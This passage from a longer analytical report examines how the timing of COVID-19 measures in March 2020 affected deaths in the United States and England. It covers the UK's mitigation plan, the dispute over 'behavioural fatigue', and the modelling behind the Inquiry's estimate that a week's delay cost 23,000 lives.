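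| Deaths averted by 3 May | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35,287 (54%) | 58,332 (89%) |
| New York metropolitan area | 18,543 (86%) | 21,319 (98%) |
| Rest of the country | about 16,700 (38%) | about 37,000 (85%) |

More than half of the deaths averted by acting one week earlier are in and around New York. In the model, acting one week earlier leaves 14% of the deaths there, and acting two weeks earlier leaves 2%. This fits the formula for the share averted almost exactly, because 14% of 14% is about 2%. The 14% figure implies that New York's outbreak was growing about sevenfold a week, or doubling every two and a half days, which is close to the fastest growth in Europe.

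The estimates for the rest of the country are harder to explain. If one week averts 38% of deaths, steady growth implies that two weeks should avert about 62%, not 85%. The national two-week figure also changed between versions of the preprint. The Week's *Researchers estimate earlier lockdowns could have prevented tens of thousands of U.S* reported it in May as about 83% of deaths. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint from July, gives 82.7%. The one-week figure for deaths fell only from 55%, in the version that the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarised under the same title, to 54%, although the figure for cases fell from 62% to 56.5%. The one-week estimate for deaths therefore looks more reliable than the two-week estimate, and New York's looks the most reliable.

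Like the formula, the model shifts official measures earlier together with voluntary distancing, including the decisions of Americans who stayed home before any order. Johns Hopkins criticises the study for grouping all of this together and crediting it to government measures. Earlier orders could have brought about only part of the change.

Pei and colleagues call their assumptions idealised. They acknowledge that uncertainty, economic concerns, logistics and the administrative process slow decisions, and that people who don't yet see much risk may be slower to comply, but they left these factors out. Even so, they argue that acting a week or two earlier was realistic, because South Korea and Italy were already responding aggressively by the end of February. Their count of deaths stops on 3 May, so it includes deaths that were only postponed beyond that date among those averted.

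### More tests, but a smaller share of infections

In the same model, the estimated ascertainment rate fell from 18% on 15 March to below 10% by 30 March. Laboratories were running many more tests, but infections were growing faster than testing. If tests find twice as many infections each week while the true number triples, the share of infections detected drops by a third every week. Confirmed cases then understate both the size of the outbreak and how quickly it is growing. The ascertainment rate began to recover only after 5 April, when growth had slowed.

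The lag is just as misleading after restrictions end, because falling case counts can make reopening look safe while infections are rising. Pei and colleagues simulated an easing on 4 May that raised R to 1.5 in every county. Infections started growing at once, but confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks. In the model, it takes about 3.6 days for a newly infected person to become infectious and another 9 days on average for a test to confirm the case, so the cases reported in those two weeks were mostly infections from before the easing. With an R of 1.5 and the model's other settings, infections grow about 6% a day, so daily infections would have more than doubled by the time the case count began to rise.

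In the simulation, counties respond two or three weeks after the easing by cutting transmission by 25% a week. Cases and deaths still rebound and peak in June. Waiting three weeks instead of two adds an average of 32,379 deaths by 1 July. The researchers warn that a 25% weekly cut may be optimistic, since a tired public might not comply as well the second time.

### Would better data have brought earlier action?

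The strongest evidence that data mattered comes from places that detected the virus. Italy sealed off towns within three days of the Codogno diagnosis. A governor with no confirmed cases has little evidence to justify closing schools, and a national estimate of hidden infections doesn't show which cities they are in. If laboratories in New York, where a week's delay mattered most, had been finding dozens of local infections in late February, the case for closing the city early would have been far easier to make.

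But officials already had several warnings. The health secretary had declared a public health emergency on 31 January, and officials could see what was happening in Wuhan and, from late February, in Lombardy. The deaths that began to appear on 29 February implied at least a thousand infections in the country, even if infections were doubling as slowly as many experts then believed. The fatality rate was uncertain, but any plausible value implied that the virus was spreading well beyond the confirmed cases.

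The national response was still slow in March, even with better data. *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission in the counties* finds that American measures began in early March and peaked only in the week ending 11 April, by which time 88% of states had stay-at-home orders. That was four weeks after the declaration of a national emergency, when case counts were rising steeply and the outbreak was clearly large. Some places had few infections and could reasonably wait longer, but states also took weeks to decide on measures and put them in place.

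The lack of tests mattered more for containing the virus in February than for closing schools and cancelling events in early March. Containment required finding infected people and isolating them, which is impossible without tests, so the faulty kit and the narrow testing criteria may well have ended whatever chance the country had. Closures and cancellations required much less information. Officials probably had enough to act on by early March, so the missing data explains only part of the delay.

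## How the UK government chose its timing in March 2020

In early March 2020, British ministers were following a plan that called for waiting, and their scientists explained it in public. The plan aimed for mitigation, which means slowing an epidemic and lowering its peak without stopping it. Under such a plan, a government can act too early as well as too late, because restrictions that end before the peak do little to lower it.

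### The plan to lower the peak

The government published its action plan on 3 March. Officials would first try to contain the virus by tracing and isolating infected people and their contacts. If that failed, they would try to slow the spread, lower the peak and push it away from winter, when hospitals are busiest. On 5 March SAGE supported asking people with symptoms and their households to isolate, starting within one to two weeks, and asking older and vulnerable people to keep apart from others about two weeks after that.

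Planners chose this staggered schedule so that restrictions would be in force around the epidemic's peak. Almost nobody was immune, and a vaccine was unlikely within a year. An epidemic that a country slows but doesn't stop keeps growing until enough people are immune, about 58% of the population at the R0 of 2.4 that modellers at Imperial College London used that month. Restrictions could spread the infections over more weeks and keep the total from overshooting that level by much, but planners thought the country could bear them for only a few months. If restrictions ended much before the peak, most people would still be susceptible.

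Planners also worried that very strong measures would lead to a second peak. On 13 March SAGE agreed unanimously that suppressing the virus completely would cause one, and thought it nearly certain that China would have one. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told BBC radio the same day that the aim was to reduce and broaden the peak, because if a country suppresses a virus very hard, it bounces back when the measures end. If it came back in winter, it would reach hospitals when they had the fewest spare beds.

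Vallance also spoke of building up some herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that the virus can't keep spreading. Ministers soon denied that this was their goal. The plan was indeed meant to protect hospitals and vulnerable people, but it could end the epidemic only through immunity from infection. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the public inquiry into the pandemic found that scientists had advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak, partly to help build that immunity.

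SAGE correctly predicted that the UK would have a second wave, which killed more people than the first, but it was wrong about China, which kept infections rare for most of the next two and a half years. Even for the UK, the prediction was a weak reason to accept infections in the spring, because people who caught the virus the following winter had better treatments than those who caught it in March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also notes that in December 2020 the UK became the first country to approve a vaccine. Nobody could have promised these advances in March, but treating infections as unavoidable meant placing almost no value on the time that suppression would gain.

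### Plans for influenza

Much of this thinking came from plans for influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its premise was that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, either where it emerged or in the UK, and that local efforts to slow it would not reliably gain time. The strategy therefore concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running.

For flu, this makes some sense. An infected person usually passes it on within about three days, so contact tracers have little time to find the next people in the chain. Factories that make flu vaccines every year can produce one for a new strain in about six months, so a country may only have to get through one wave. COVID-19 passed from person to person more slowly, which made stopping it more realistic than stopping flu. Nobody had ever made a vaccine against a human coronavirus, so waiting for one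 looked less realistic than it would for flu.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) concludes that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had considered other diseases but expected outbreaks of them to stay small. *Coronavirus* (2021), a joint report by the House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees, describes an official risk assessment that estimated an emerging infection would cause about 100 deaths and rated it less likely than a flu pandemic. The government had no plan for a disease that could infect as many people as flu but was too dangerous to let spread.

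The MPs call the resulting approach fatalistic and criticise British scientists and ministers for not seriously considering what East Asian countries were doing. By early March new cases had fallen steeply in China and were beginning to fall in South Korea. It was therefore no longer reasonable to assume that nothing could make infections fall, though one could still reasonably doubt that Britain would copy Wuhan's methods or that the decline would last.

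### Behavioural fatigue

The plan also depended on a belief that people would tire of restrictions. At a press conference on 9 March, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, warned that if restrictions began too early, people would understandably get fatigued. On 12 March, in remarks quoted in The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, he again raised the idea and presented it as part of the science. He said people start with the best of intentions, but "enthusiasm at a certain point starts to flag". The concern was that this would happen at the peak, when the country most needed people's cooperation.

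This claim, which became known as behavioural fatigue, was not the advice of SPI-B, SAGE's subgroup of behavioural scientists. According to its minutes, SAGE accepted on 13 March, the day after Whitty's remarks, that people might find some behaviours hard to keep up, but said this should not be a reason to delay a measure when the epidemiology called for it. Robert West, a member of SPI-B, told the BBC that the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and did not exist in the scientific literature. By 16 March, more than 600 British behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence.

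Nobody has established where the term came from, but ministers had several sources of behavioural advice. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he came to SAGE from NERVTAG, the government's standing committee on respiratory viruses, where he had been the behavioural scientist (*18 October 2023*, 2023). David Halpern's Behavioural Insights Team, often called the "nudge unit", worked for the government separately. Halpern says in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that early requests came from "multiple and evolving sources", including the health secretary, Matt Hancock, and the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings. He also worked with Whitty and Vallance.

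This made it hard to tell who was responsible for a piece of advice. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the judge who chairs the inquiry, describes a fragmented system with little accountability and gives behavioural fatigue as an example. When officials revived the behavioural group in February 2020, they removed "communications" from its name and remit because they considered communications a job for government. Hallett thinks they confused the messages with the science behind them. As a result, the scientists who knew most about compliance did not necessarily see what officials were about to tell the public about it.

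According to Nation.Cymru, Hallett concluded that the theory has "no grounding in behavioural science". That is a fair description of the term. People do sometimes tire of restrictions, but that does not by itself show that waiting was justified.

Compliance in the first lockdown was very high. The COVID-19 Social Study, a large survey by University College London, found that more than 90% of adults said they were following most of the rules. The share who said they followed every rule fell over the following months, but most people still reported following most of the rules when England locked down for the third time in January 2021, after nearly a year of restrictions. People probably overstated their own compliance, but if they had tired of the rules within weeks, the survey would have shown a much larger drop.

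Compliance also depended on more than time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the simple "Stay at Home" message maximised compliance in the first lockdown, while later rules were so complicated that people struggled to know which applied to them. It also found that reports of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers damaged public confidence. Someone who stopped complying in the autumn may have been confused, angry or unable to afford time off work, and none of these is a reason to start restrictions later.

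Even if people do tire of restrictions, the argument for delay works only if the peak is far away. Starting from SAGE's upper estimate of 10,000 cases and its doubling time of five to seven days, the UK would take 11 doublings, or 8 to 11 weeks, to reach 20 million cases, and people could plausibly have tired by then. But if the true number was five times higher and doubled every three days, the country would reach 20 million in under four weeks. Measures that began at once would then have had to last about a month to cover the peak, and few people thought the public would tire that quickly.

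At England's growth rate, a lockdown that began a week later started with 3.8 times as many infections. If infections halve every two weeks during a lockdown, reversing that increase takes almost four weeks. A government that wanted infections to fall but worried about public fatigue should therefore have wanted to start sooner, because delay would make the lockdown longer.

It is hard to say how much the fear that people would tire of restrictions influenced the decision. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a behavioural scientist attributed the initial delay to this fear. Hancock told MPs in 2021 that the government had been clearly advised that people would tolerate a lockdown for only a limited period, and that this proved wrong. Cummings described a stronger assumption, that the British public would not accept a lockdown at all. But the epidemiological plan already called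 for holding measures back until nearer the peak, so the government would probably have waited even without concerns about fatigue. Those concerns made the plan easier to defend and made people who wanted to act sooner look naive about human nature.

### From 10 to 23 March

The Cheltenham racing festival opened on 10 March and drew about 250,000 visits over the week. That day, Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial modellers and sat on SAGE, emailed Downing Street to warn what the mitigation plan would mean for deaths and the health service. He later said in evidence that he had stepped outside his role as a scientific adviser to make people focus on the consequences of current trends. Usually, SAGE agreed a summary and its two chairs presented it to ministers. Ferguson's email suggests he doubted that this process was conveying how bad the forecasts were.

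The government gave up on containment on 12 March. It asked anyone with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days, and stopped testing people outside hospital. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned that many more families would lose loved ones before their time, but he left schools open and let large events continue. Hugh Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports that the inquiry thought containment had already failed by then. Scientists hadn't advised a change sooner because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, didn't want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. He preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that containment had failed. This caution made it hard to argue for restrictions on people who had no link to a known case,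 because the official aim was still containment.

By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it was clear that cases were several times higher than previously estimated and that merely slowing the spread risked overwhelming hospitals. Inside Downing Street, Cummings and a few officials compared the forecasts with the number of hospital beds and concluded that the plan would end in disaster. They told Johnson so on 14 March. According to Cummings, there was no lockdown plan, so officials had to start making one that weekend.

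SAGE advised on 16 March that further social distancing should begin as soon as possible. That afternoon Johnson asked everyone to avoid pubs and theatres, work from home if they could and stop non-essential contact. If one person in a household had symptoms, the whole household was to stay home for 14 days. These measures were not legally binding. At the growth rate Arnold and colleagues estimated for England before the first measures, infections would have doubled in the four days since Johnson's previous announcement.

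Ferguson's team published its forecasts the same day. With no measures, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best mitigation policy, which combined isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70, would still have led to around 250,000 deaths and a peak that needed at least eight times the available intensive care beds. The team recommended suppression, meaning measures strong enough to hold R below 1. It agreed with the planners about a second wave, since the epidemic in the model returned whenever the measures ended. It therefore proposed keeping the measures going, or switching them on and off, until a vaccine arrived.

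The government then added restrictions every few days. On 18 March it announced that schools would close to most pupils after 20 March, and on 20 March it ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to shut. SAGE heard on 23 March that London could run out of hospital capacity within ten days, and that evening Johnson told people they must stay at home. The regulations for England came into force three days later.

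On 23 March nobody could tell from the case figures whether the advice of 16 March had worked. Pellis and colleagues estimated that a measure took about nine days to affect the figures, and only seven had passed. Waiting another week for evidence would have been very risky. The inquiry rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, and says that all four UK governments received clear and compelling advice to impose it. It also says that earlier advisory measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, and that, given the situation by March, the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to its preferred modelling, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England.

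### Why it took so long

Poor data explains much of the government's timing and is the most sympathetic explanation for it. Scientists who overestimated both the doubling time and how far the UK was behind Italy had reason to think they could wait. But recognizing the plan's biggest problem did not require knowing how many people were infected or how fast the number was growing.

An epidemic that ended after 58% of the UK population had caught the virus would have infected about 39 million people. Ferguson's team assumed, largely from Chinese data, that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 30% of those would need intensive care for about ten days. This gives about 510,000 intensive care patients and 5.1 million days of care. The UK had roughly 5,000 intensive care beds. Even if COVID-19 patients had filled every bed continuously, treating them all would have taken nearly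 three years. Shielding older people would have reduced the number of patients, but treating even half as many would have taken almost a year and a half. Flattening the peak over a spring and summer therefore could not have kept demand within intensive care capacity, however accurately SAGE timed it.

The House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees blame the UK's slow response on a consensus between scientists and ministers. They conclude that the gradual approach was a deliberate policy that official scientific advisers proposed and all four UK governments adopted, and that it did not result from bureaucratic delay or from ministers ignoring their advisers. They rank the early decisions on lockdown and distancing, and the advice behind them, among the most important public health failures in British history.

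SAGE may have made this consensus harder to question by giving ministers a single view agreed across disciplines. Hallett reports that its chairs, Vallance and Whitty, said their advice was aligned on the vast majority of occasions, but their disagreements mattered. In evidence in November 2023, Whitty said that he had put more weight than some colleagues on the harm that restrictions would do, especially to poor and isolated people. He also said that, with hindsight, the UK had gone a bit too late. His concern was legitimate, but weighing one harm against another is a political judgement, and it reached ministers partly as advice about timing.

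Ministers did not clearly say what they wanted to achieve. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry praises the quality of SAGE's advice but finds that the lack of clearly stated objectives limited its effectiveness. SAGE does not make policy, so its answers depend on what ministers ask. A modeller who is asked how to get the lowest peak from three months of restrictions will recommend holding some of them back, but if asked how to keep patients within the available beds, will say that infections have to start falling soon. Until 13 March the government was mostly asking the first question, and nobody had decided how many deaths would be too many.

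The inquiry emphasises slow government more than the MPs do. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month" and says that all four governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* adds that the cabinet did not meet during the half-term break and that Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency committee meetings that month.

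These explanations fit different periods. Because the government moved slowly in February, the UK entered March with little testing and no plan for a lockdown. In the first half of March, SAGE was still advising staged measures and opposing complete suppression, so a faster government would mostly have carried out the same plan sooner. The MPs' explanation is better for that period. It works less well after 13 March, when the reasons for waiting no longer held. The government then took three days to issue advice and another seven to impose a lockdown, largely because it was working out an alternative that it could have prepared in February.

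In its formal response on 25 March 2026, the current government accepted most of the inquiry's criticism and broadly agreed with its 19 recommendations (UK Government, 2026). The first failure it listed from the inquiry's findings was not responding quickly enough. Updated crisis guidance now recommends two cabinet committees in a major emergency, one for strategy and one for operations. Officials will also update the register of experts who can join SAGE, and are considering open calls to find people they would not usually consult.

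Publishing scientific advice sooner might have helped more than any other change in March 2020. SAGE's advice did not begin to appear until 29 May, so outside modellers who thought infections were doubling every three days could not see or challenge the longer doubling time SAGE was using. The government now promises to publish SAGE papers as soon as practicable, but it reserves the right to withhold advice if it thinks publication could cause harm.

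## What one week cost in England: the estimates and the dispute over them

British scientists and ministers began arguing about the delay before the first wave ended. On 7 June 2020, as Arnold and colleagues recount, the epidemiologist John Edmunds, a member of SAGE, said in an interview that the delay had probably "cost a lot of lives". Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said that the government "took the right decisions at the right time". Three days later, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London said that locking down a week earlier could have halved the number of deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2025 figure of 23,000 deaths comes from a model that Ferguson helped to build.

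### The Imperial model

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, reconstructed the English epidemic from its start to early December 2020. Their compartment model divides people by age and gives care home residents and workers their own groups. Seriously ill people move through hospital in stages, from a general ward to intensive care and back. The researchers used the records of 17,702 patients to estimate how long each stage lasts and how often patients die in it.

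The researchers fitted the model separately to each of England's seven health service regions, matching several kinds of data at once, including deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibodies in blood donors. Combining these data makes the results less dependent on who could get a test. The model's transmission rate changes linearly between the dates of major policy changes. They estimated that R0 was 2.8 and that R had fallen to 0.68 by the middle of the first lockdown.

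The team then moved the start of the lockdown by a week in each direction and counted deaths up to 1 July:

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The earlier start averts 23,000 deaths, or 47%. Subtracting the ends of the interval from 48,600 gives about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths averted, so even if the model's assumptions are correct, the share could be anywhere from 21% to 67%.

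Timing mattered most in regions where the epidemic was less established. A week's delay would have raised deaths by an estimated 117% in London and 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, although both figures are very uncertain. London's epidemic started about two weeks before most of the country's, so immunity would probably have slowed another week of growth more there than elsewhere.

Changing when the lockdown ended had a much smaller effect. Lifting it two weeks sooner would have added about 9,400 deaths by 2 December, though the interval includes zero, and lifting it two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300. A week at the start mattered more than two weeks at the end because infections were multiplying in March, while by May they were far fewer and falling.

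### Fitting the growth directly

Arnold and colleagues distrusted models of this kind, because the results depend on quantities that are hard to measure, such as how long people stay infectious. They instead worked from the growth of confirmed cases, using tests from hospitals and public health laboratories between 3 March and 1 June.

If the running total of cases grows by 21% a day, each day's new cases are 21% of the previous day's total. A plot of new cases against the total is therefore a straight line that bends when the growth rate changes. The researchers tried every plausible pair of dates for two bends, allowing each measure up to 21 days to show an effect. In the best fits, the first bend fell between 20 and 23 March and the second between 3 and 7 April. New cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day before the first bend, by 1.06 between the two and by 0.96 after the second.

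For the counterfactual, they moved both bends a week earlier and ran 100,000 simulations with randomly varying growth. Confirmed cases by 1 June fell from about 158,000 to 41,000, or 74%. Moving both bends two weeks earlier reduced cases by 93%. Both reductions match the formula 1 − e^(−rT), because moving both bends shifts the entire response.

To estimate deaths, Arnold and colleagues divided recorded deaths by confirmed cases and applied the same ratio to the smaller epidemic. They estimated that acting a week earlier would have saved about 34,000 lives, counting every death with COVID-19 on the certificate, or about 21,000, counting only deaths in hospital. They consider these estimates less certain than those for cases. With fewer patients, hospitals might have saved a larger share of them, which would make the true benefit larger than estimated.

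An earlier start would also have shortened the lockdown. New cases took 69 days to fall to the level of 1 June, about 636 a day, and would have taken 35 days if both measures had come a week earlier. At a decline of 4% a day, reversing a 3.8-fold increase takes about 33 days, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. A lockdown that began on 17 March could have reached the same level of infection by about 21 April. If the measures had come two weeks earlier, cases would never have risen above that level.

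Arnold and colleagues also cite two compartment models of the whole UK, by Dagpunar and by Dropkin, with similar results to their own. The American estimate by Pei and colleagues is lower for a one-week shift:

| Study | Place and end of count | Averted, one week earlier | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | England, 1 July | 47% of deaths | 23,000 |
| Arnold and colleagues | England, 1 June | 74% of cases | 34,000 |
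| Dagpunar | UK, first wave | 72% of deaths | 28,000 |
| Dropkin | UK, 9 June | – | 30,000 |
| Pei and colleagues | United States, 3 May | 54% of deaths | 35,000 |

The similar British results support one another less than they appear to, because the models all describe the same epidemic, and any model that shifts the whole response earlier during fast growth will show a large share of the harm averted. The results all indicate that a week's delay did great harm, but they don't identify which part of the response made that week matter so much.

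### How an estimate became a finding

Ferguson gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry an estimate, based on the paper by Knock and colleagues, that locking down a week earlier would have meant 48% fewer deaths. The Inquiry subtracted the estimated deaths from the actual number to get 23,000. Knock and colleagues had written that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced the toll. In the executive summary of its report, the Inquiry wrote that "modelling has established" this, and in a shorter summary it wrote "Modelling shows". Hallett was more careful in her statement for the Inquiry, saying that "the evidence suggests" it. The BBC reported without qualification that the week's delay had "led to 23,000 more deaths".

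The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected to the Inquiry's wording on 19 February 2026. Its head, Humpherson (2026), told the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result and could mislead the public. He pointed out that even a wide interval omits uncertainty from a model's assumptions. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusion that the lockdown came too late.

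His other objection was more serious. The executive summary presented 23,000 as the effect of imposing the mandatory lockdown a week earlier. But Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model also brought forward the advisory measures of 16 March, so in the model those measures began on about 9 March and the lockdown on about 16 March. Humpherson acknowledged that the paper did not spell this out.

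In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive", noted that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have", and promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. But he stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said was based on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard. On the advisory measures, he replied that the paper hadn't made the point clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", because the main report already explains that models are uncertain and depend on assumptions.

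That reply answers the first objection but not the second. Uncertainty is a reason to put a wide range around 23,000. But because of the advisory measures, the figure combines the effects of two measures, and a wider range would not separate them.

### Moving one measure at a time

A simple calculation with Arnold's growth factors shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose infections grow by 21% a day until 16 March, grow by 6% a day for the next week, and fall by 4% a day from 23 March until the wave ends. Suppose also that each change takes effect at once, immunity has no effect, and people respond the same way whatever the date.

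If there are 1,000 new infections on 16 March, about 5,800 people have caught the virus by the end of that day. The following week adds 8,900, and daily infections reach about 1,500. The long decline then adds 36,100, for a total of about 50,700.

If the lockdown starts on 16 March and the advisory measures keep their original dates, the week of 6% growth disappears and infections begin to fall from 1,000 a day. The decline adds 24,000 to the original 5,800, so the total is 29,800, which is 41% lower. If both measures come a week earlier, the whole wave is 3.8 times smaller and the total is 13,400, which is 74% lower.

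Moving only the advisory measures to 9 March reduces the total by 57%, to about 21,700. In this example, the date of the advice matters more than the date of the lockdown because the advice cuts growth from 21% to 6%, while the lockdown changes 6% growth to a 4% fall. But advice alone would not have ended the wave at these rates, because infections were still growing under it.

The example shortens the middle period, which lasted 11 to 17 days in Arnold's best fits. The result hardly changes with two weeks of 6% growth, when moving only the lockdown by a week averts 38% of infections. If the estimate of 23,000 deaths fell in the same proportion as in the one-week example, the lockdown alone would account for about 13,000. This is only a rough guide to the Imperial model, where transmission changes more gradually, but the number of deaths due to the lockdown's date is probably well below the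 published figure.

Even the advisory measures may get too much credit. Using Pellis's figure of nine days from infection to hospital, a slowdown in hospital tests on 20 to 23 March points to infections around 11 to 14 March, before the advice of 16 March. Some people had probably begun to keep their distance on their own, and others were following the request of 12 March to stay at home with a cough or fever. Arnold and colleagues assume that government policy caused the changes in growth. They argue that an early epidemic rarely slows by itself while most people are still susceptible. This rules out immunity as the cause, but fear could also have led people to change their behaviour.

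### Heneghan and Jefferson's criticism

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who write the newsletter Trust the Evidence, responded to the Inquiry's report in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025). They call the report thorough but complain that the Inquiry often takes premises at face value and doesn't adequately consider alternative explanations. They also say it doesn't thoroughly justify conclusions such as "too little, too late".

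Heneghan and Jefferson set out their main argument about timing in *When the Curve Turned — and the Silence Began* (March 2026). They note that UK deaths peaked on 8 April 2020. If people who died had typically caught the virus about three weeks earlier, infections must have peaked in mid-March, before the lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood also concludes that infections were probably falling by the time lockdown began, and he doubts the Imperial team's estimate of avoidable deaths for that reason.

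Three weeks before 8 April is 18 March, which is before the lockdown but two days after the advisory measures. If infections did peak then, the peak would count heavily against the claim that the lockdown's date made the difference. It would count much less against the claim that the week did. In the example above, suppose infections had been falling by 2% a day between 16 and 23 March when they were growing by 6% before:

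| Brought forward one week | Averted if infections grew 6% a day in the week before lockdown | Averted if they fell 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory measures and lockdown | 74% | 74% |
| Advisory measures only | 57% | 71% |
| Lockdown only | 41% | 10% |

Reversing the epidemic's growth a week earlier would have prevented three quarters of the infections, whatever caused the reversal. If Heneghan and Jefferson are right about the peak, almost all of that benefit would have come from earlier advice and voluntary distancing rather than an earlier legal order.

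Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports further criticisms from a post the two wrote in February. They argue that models like this one explore "what ifs" and can't establish what would have happened. This is true of any counterfactual, but Knock and colleagues fitted their model to an epidemic that had already taken place, so it has a firmer basis than the scenarios ministers saw in advance. Johnston also reports their claim that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, which is wrong because *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

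A better criticism in the same article is that the model has to assume how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March, and in the counterfactual the advisory measures come only about four days later. People might well have complied less then than they did on 16 March, when Italy had been locked down for a week. If so, both English studies overestimate the effect of starting earlier.

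### Why the Imperial estimate is lower

Knock's reduction of 47% is far below Arnold's 74%, although both studies shift the advisory measures and the lockdown together. Their intervals for deaths with measures a week earlier don't overlap. Arnold's runs from 8,900 to 14,800, and Knock's starts at 15,900.

Care homes probably explain most of the gap. Arnold and colleagues apply one ratio of deaths to cases throughout, so they assume that deaths in care homes would have fallen by 74%, the same as deaths elsewhere. They warn against relying on this assumption because, they write, England had at least two epidemics at the time, and the one in care homes owed much to a shortage of protective equipment and the transfer of patients from hospitals. About 13,600 of the 34,000 deaths they count as averted were outside hospitals. Their estimate for hospitals alone, about 21,000, is close to Knock's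 total of 23,000.

Knock and colleagues modelled care homes separately and found that infections there kept rising during the lockdown. The risk to residents peaked on 31 March in London and on 20 April in the East of England, while R in the wider community was well below 1. Halving contact between residents and the general population barely changed the number of care home deaths, because close contact between staff and residents spread the virus even if it had entered a home only a few times. An earlier lockdown would also have protected residents largely by reducing how often the virus entered homes, so in this model it would have helped them less than everyone else.

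The three totals from the Imperial model fit this explanation. Locking down a week earlier divides deaths by 1.9, while locking down a week later multiplies them by 2.7. The two factors would be equal if growth had been steady and every death had depended on the lockdown date in the same way. The second would be larger if some deaths would have happened whichever of the three dates was chosen. The totals match exactly if there were about 17,000 such deaths and the other 31,600 multiplied by 3.7 for each week of delay. Care homes accounted for 28% of deaths by 1 August, or about 14,000, and 3.7 is almost the same as the weekly growth factor of 3.8 that follows from Arnold's estimate.

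This calculation fits three unknowns to only three totals, so a good match proves little, and the intervals around the totals are wide. Still, it suggests the two teams may agree about how fast the epidemic was growing in the community and disagree mainly about who an earlier lockdown would have protected.

The Imperial model may overestimate how much the virus would have spread in care homes if measures had come earlier. It treats all the homes in a region as one large unit, so the virus spreads through the whole sector once it gets in. With fewer infections outside, some homes might have had no outbreak. Knock and colleagues don't think this simplification affects their conclusions much, because staff often worked in several homes and carried the virus between them. But they say it may partly explain why the model had difficulty reproducing the peak in care homes. If people had responded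 to earlier measures as they did to the real ones, the number of deaths averted would probably have been between the two estimates.

Arnold's use of confirmed cases could also matter, because the growth factor would be too high if hospitals were finding a rising share of infections in March. Arnold and colleagues argue that the criteria and capacity for hospital testing stayed fairly stable. Another difference that could matter is that their growth changes abruptly at each bend, while transmission in the Imperial model can change gradually between policy dates. Averaging over several pairs of dates smooths out the abrupt changes in Arnold's estimate.

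### Deaths after the first wave

Both studies cover only the period up to the summer of 2020, so neither estimates how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented over the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune by the autumn.

Their estimates for England's second lockdown, in November 2020, suggest that this was a real danger. Schools stayed open, and R fell only to 0.88. Without immunity from the first wave, R would have been about 1.05, so infections would have kept growing during the lockdown. With half that immunity, R would have been roughly midway between those values, and infections would have fallen very slowly.

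Some of the 23,000 people might therefore have died the following winter, although the disease had become less deadly by then. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% by its end. They also say that England could have avoided the larger second wave by bringing in the autumn restrictions earlier.

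## Staying home before being told to: Sweden, American counties and the question of what lockdowns added

Many people had seen the news from Italy and cancelled plans before any government told them to. The English estimates of the harm done by a week's delay attribute the slowdown in March 2020 to government measures. If voluntary distancing caused most of the slowdown, the date of a lockdown mattered less than those estimates suggest.

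### American counties under different orders

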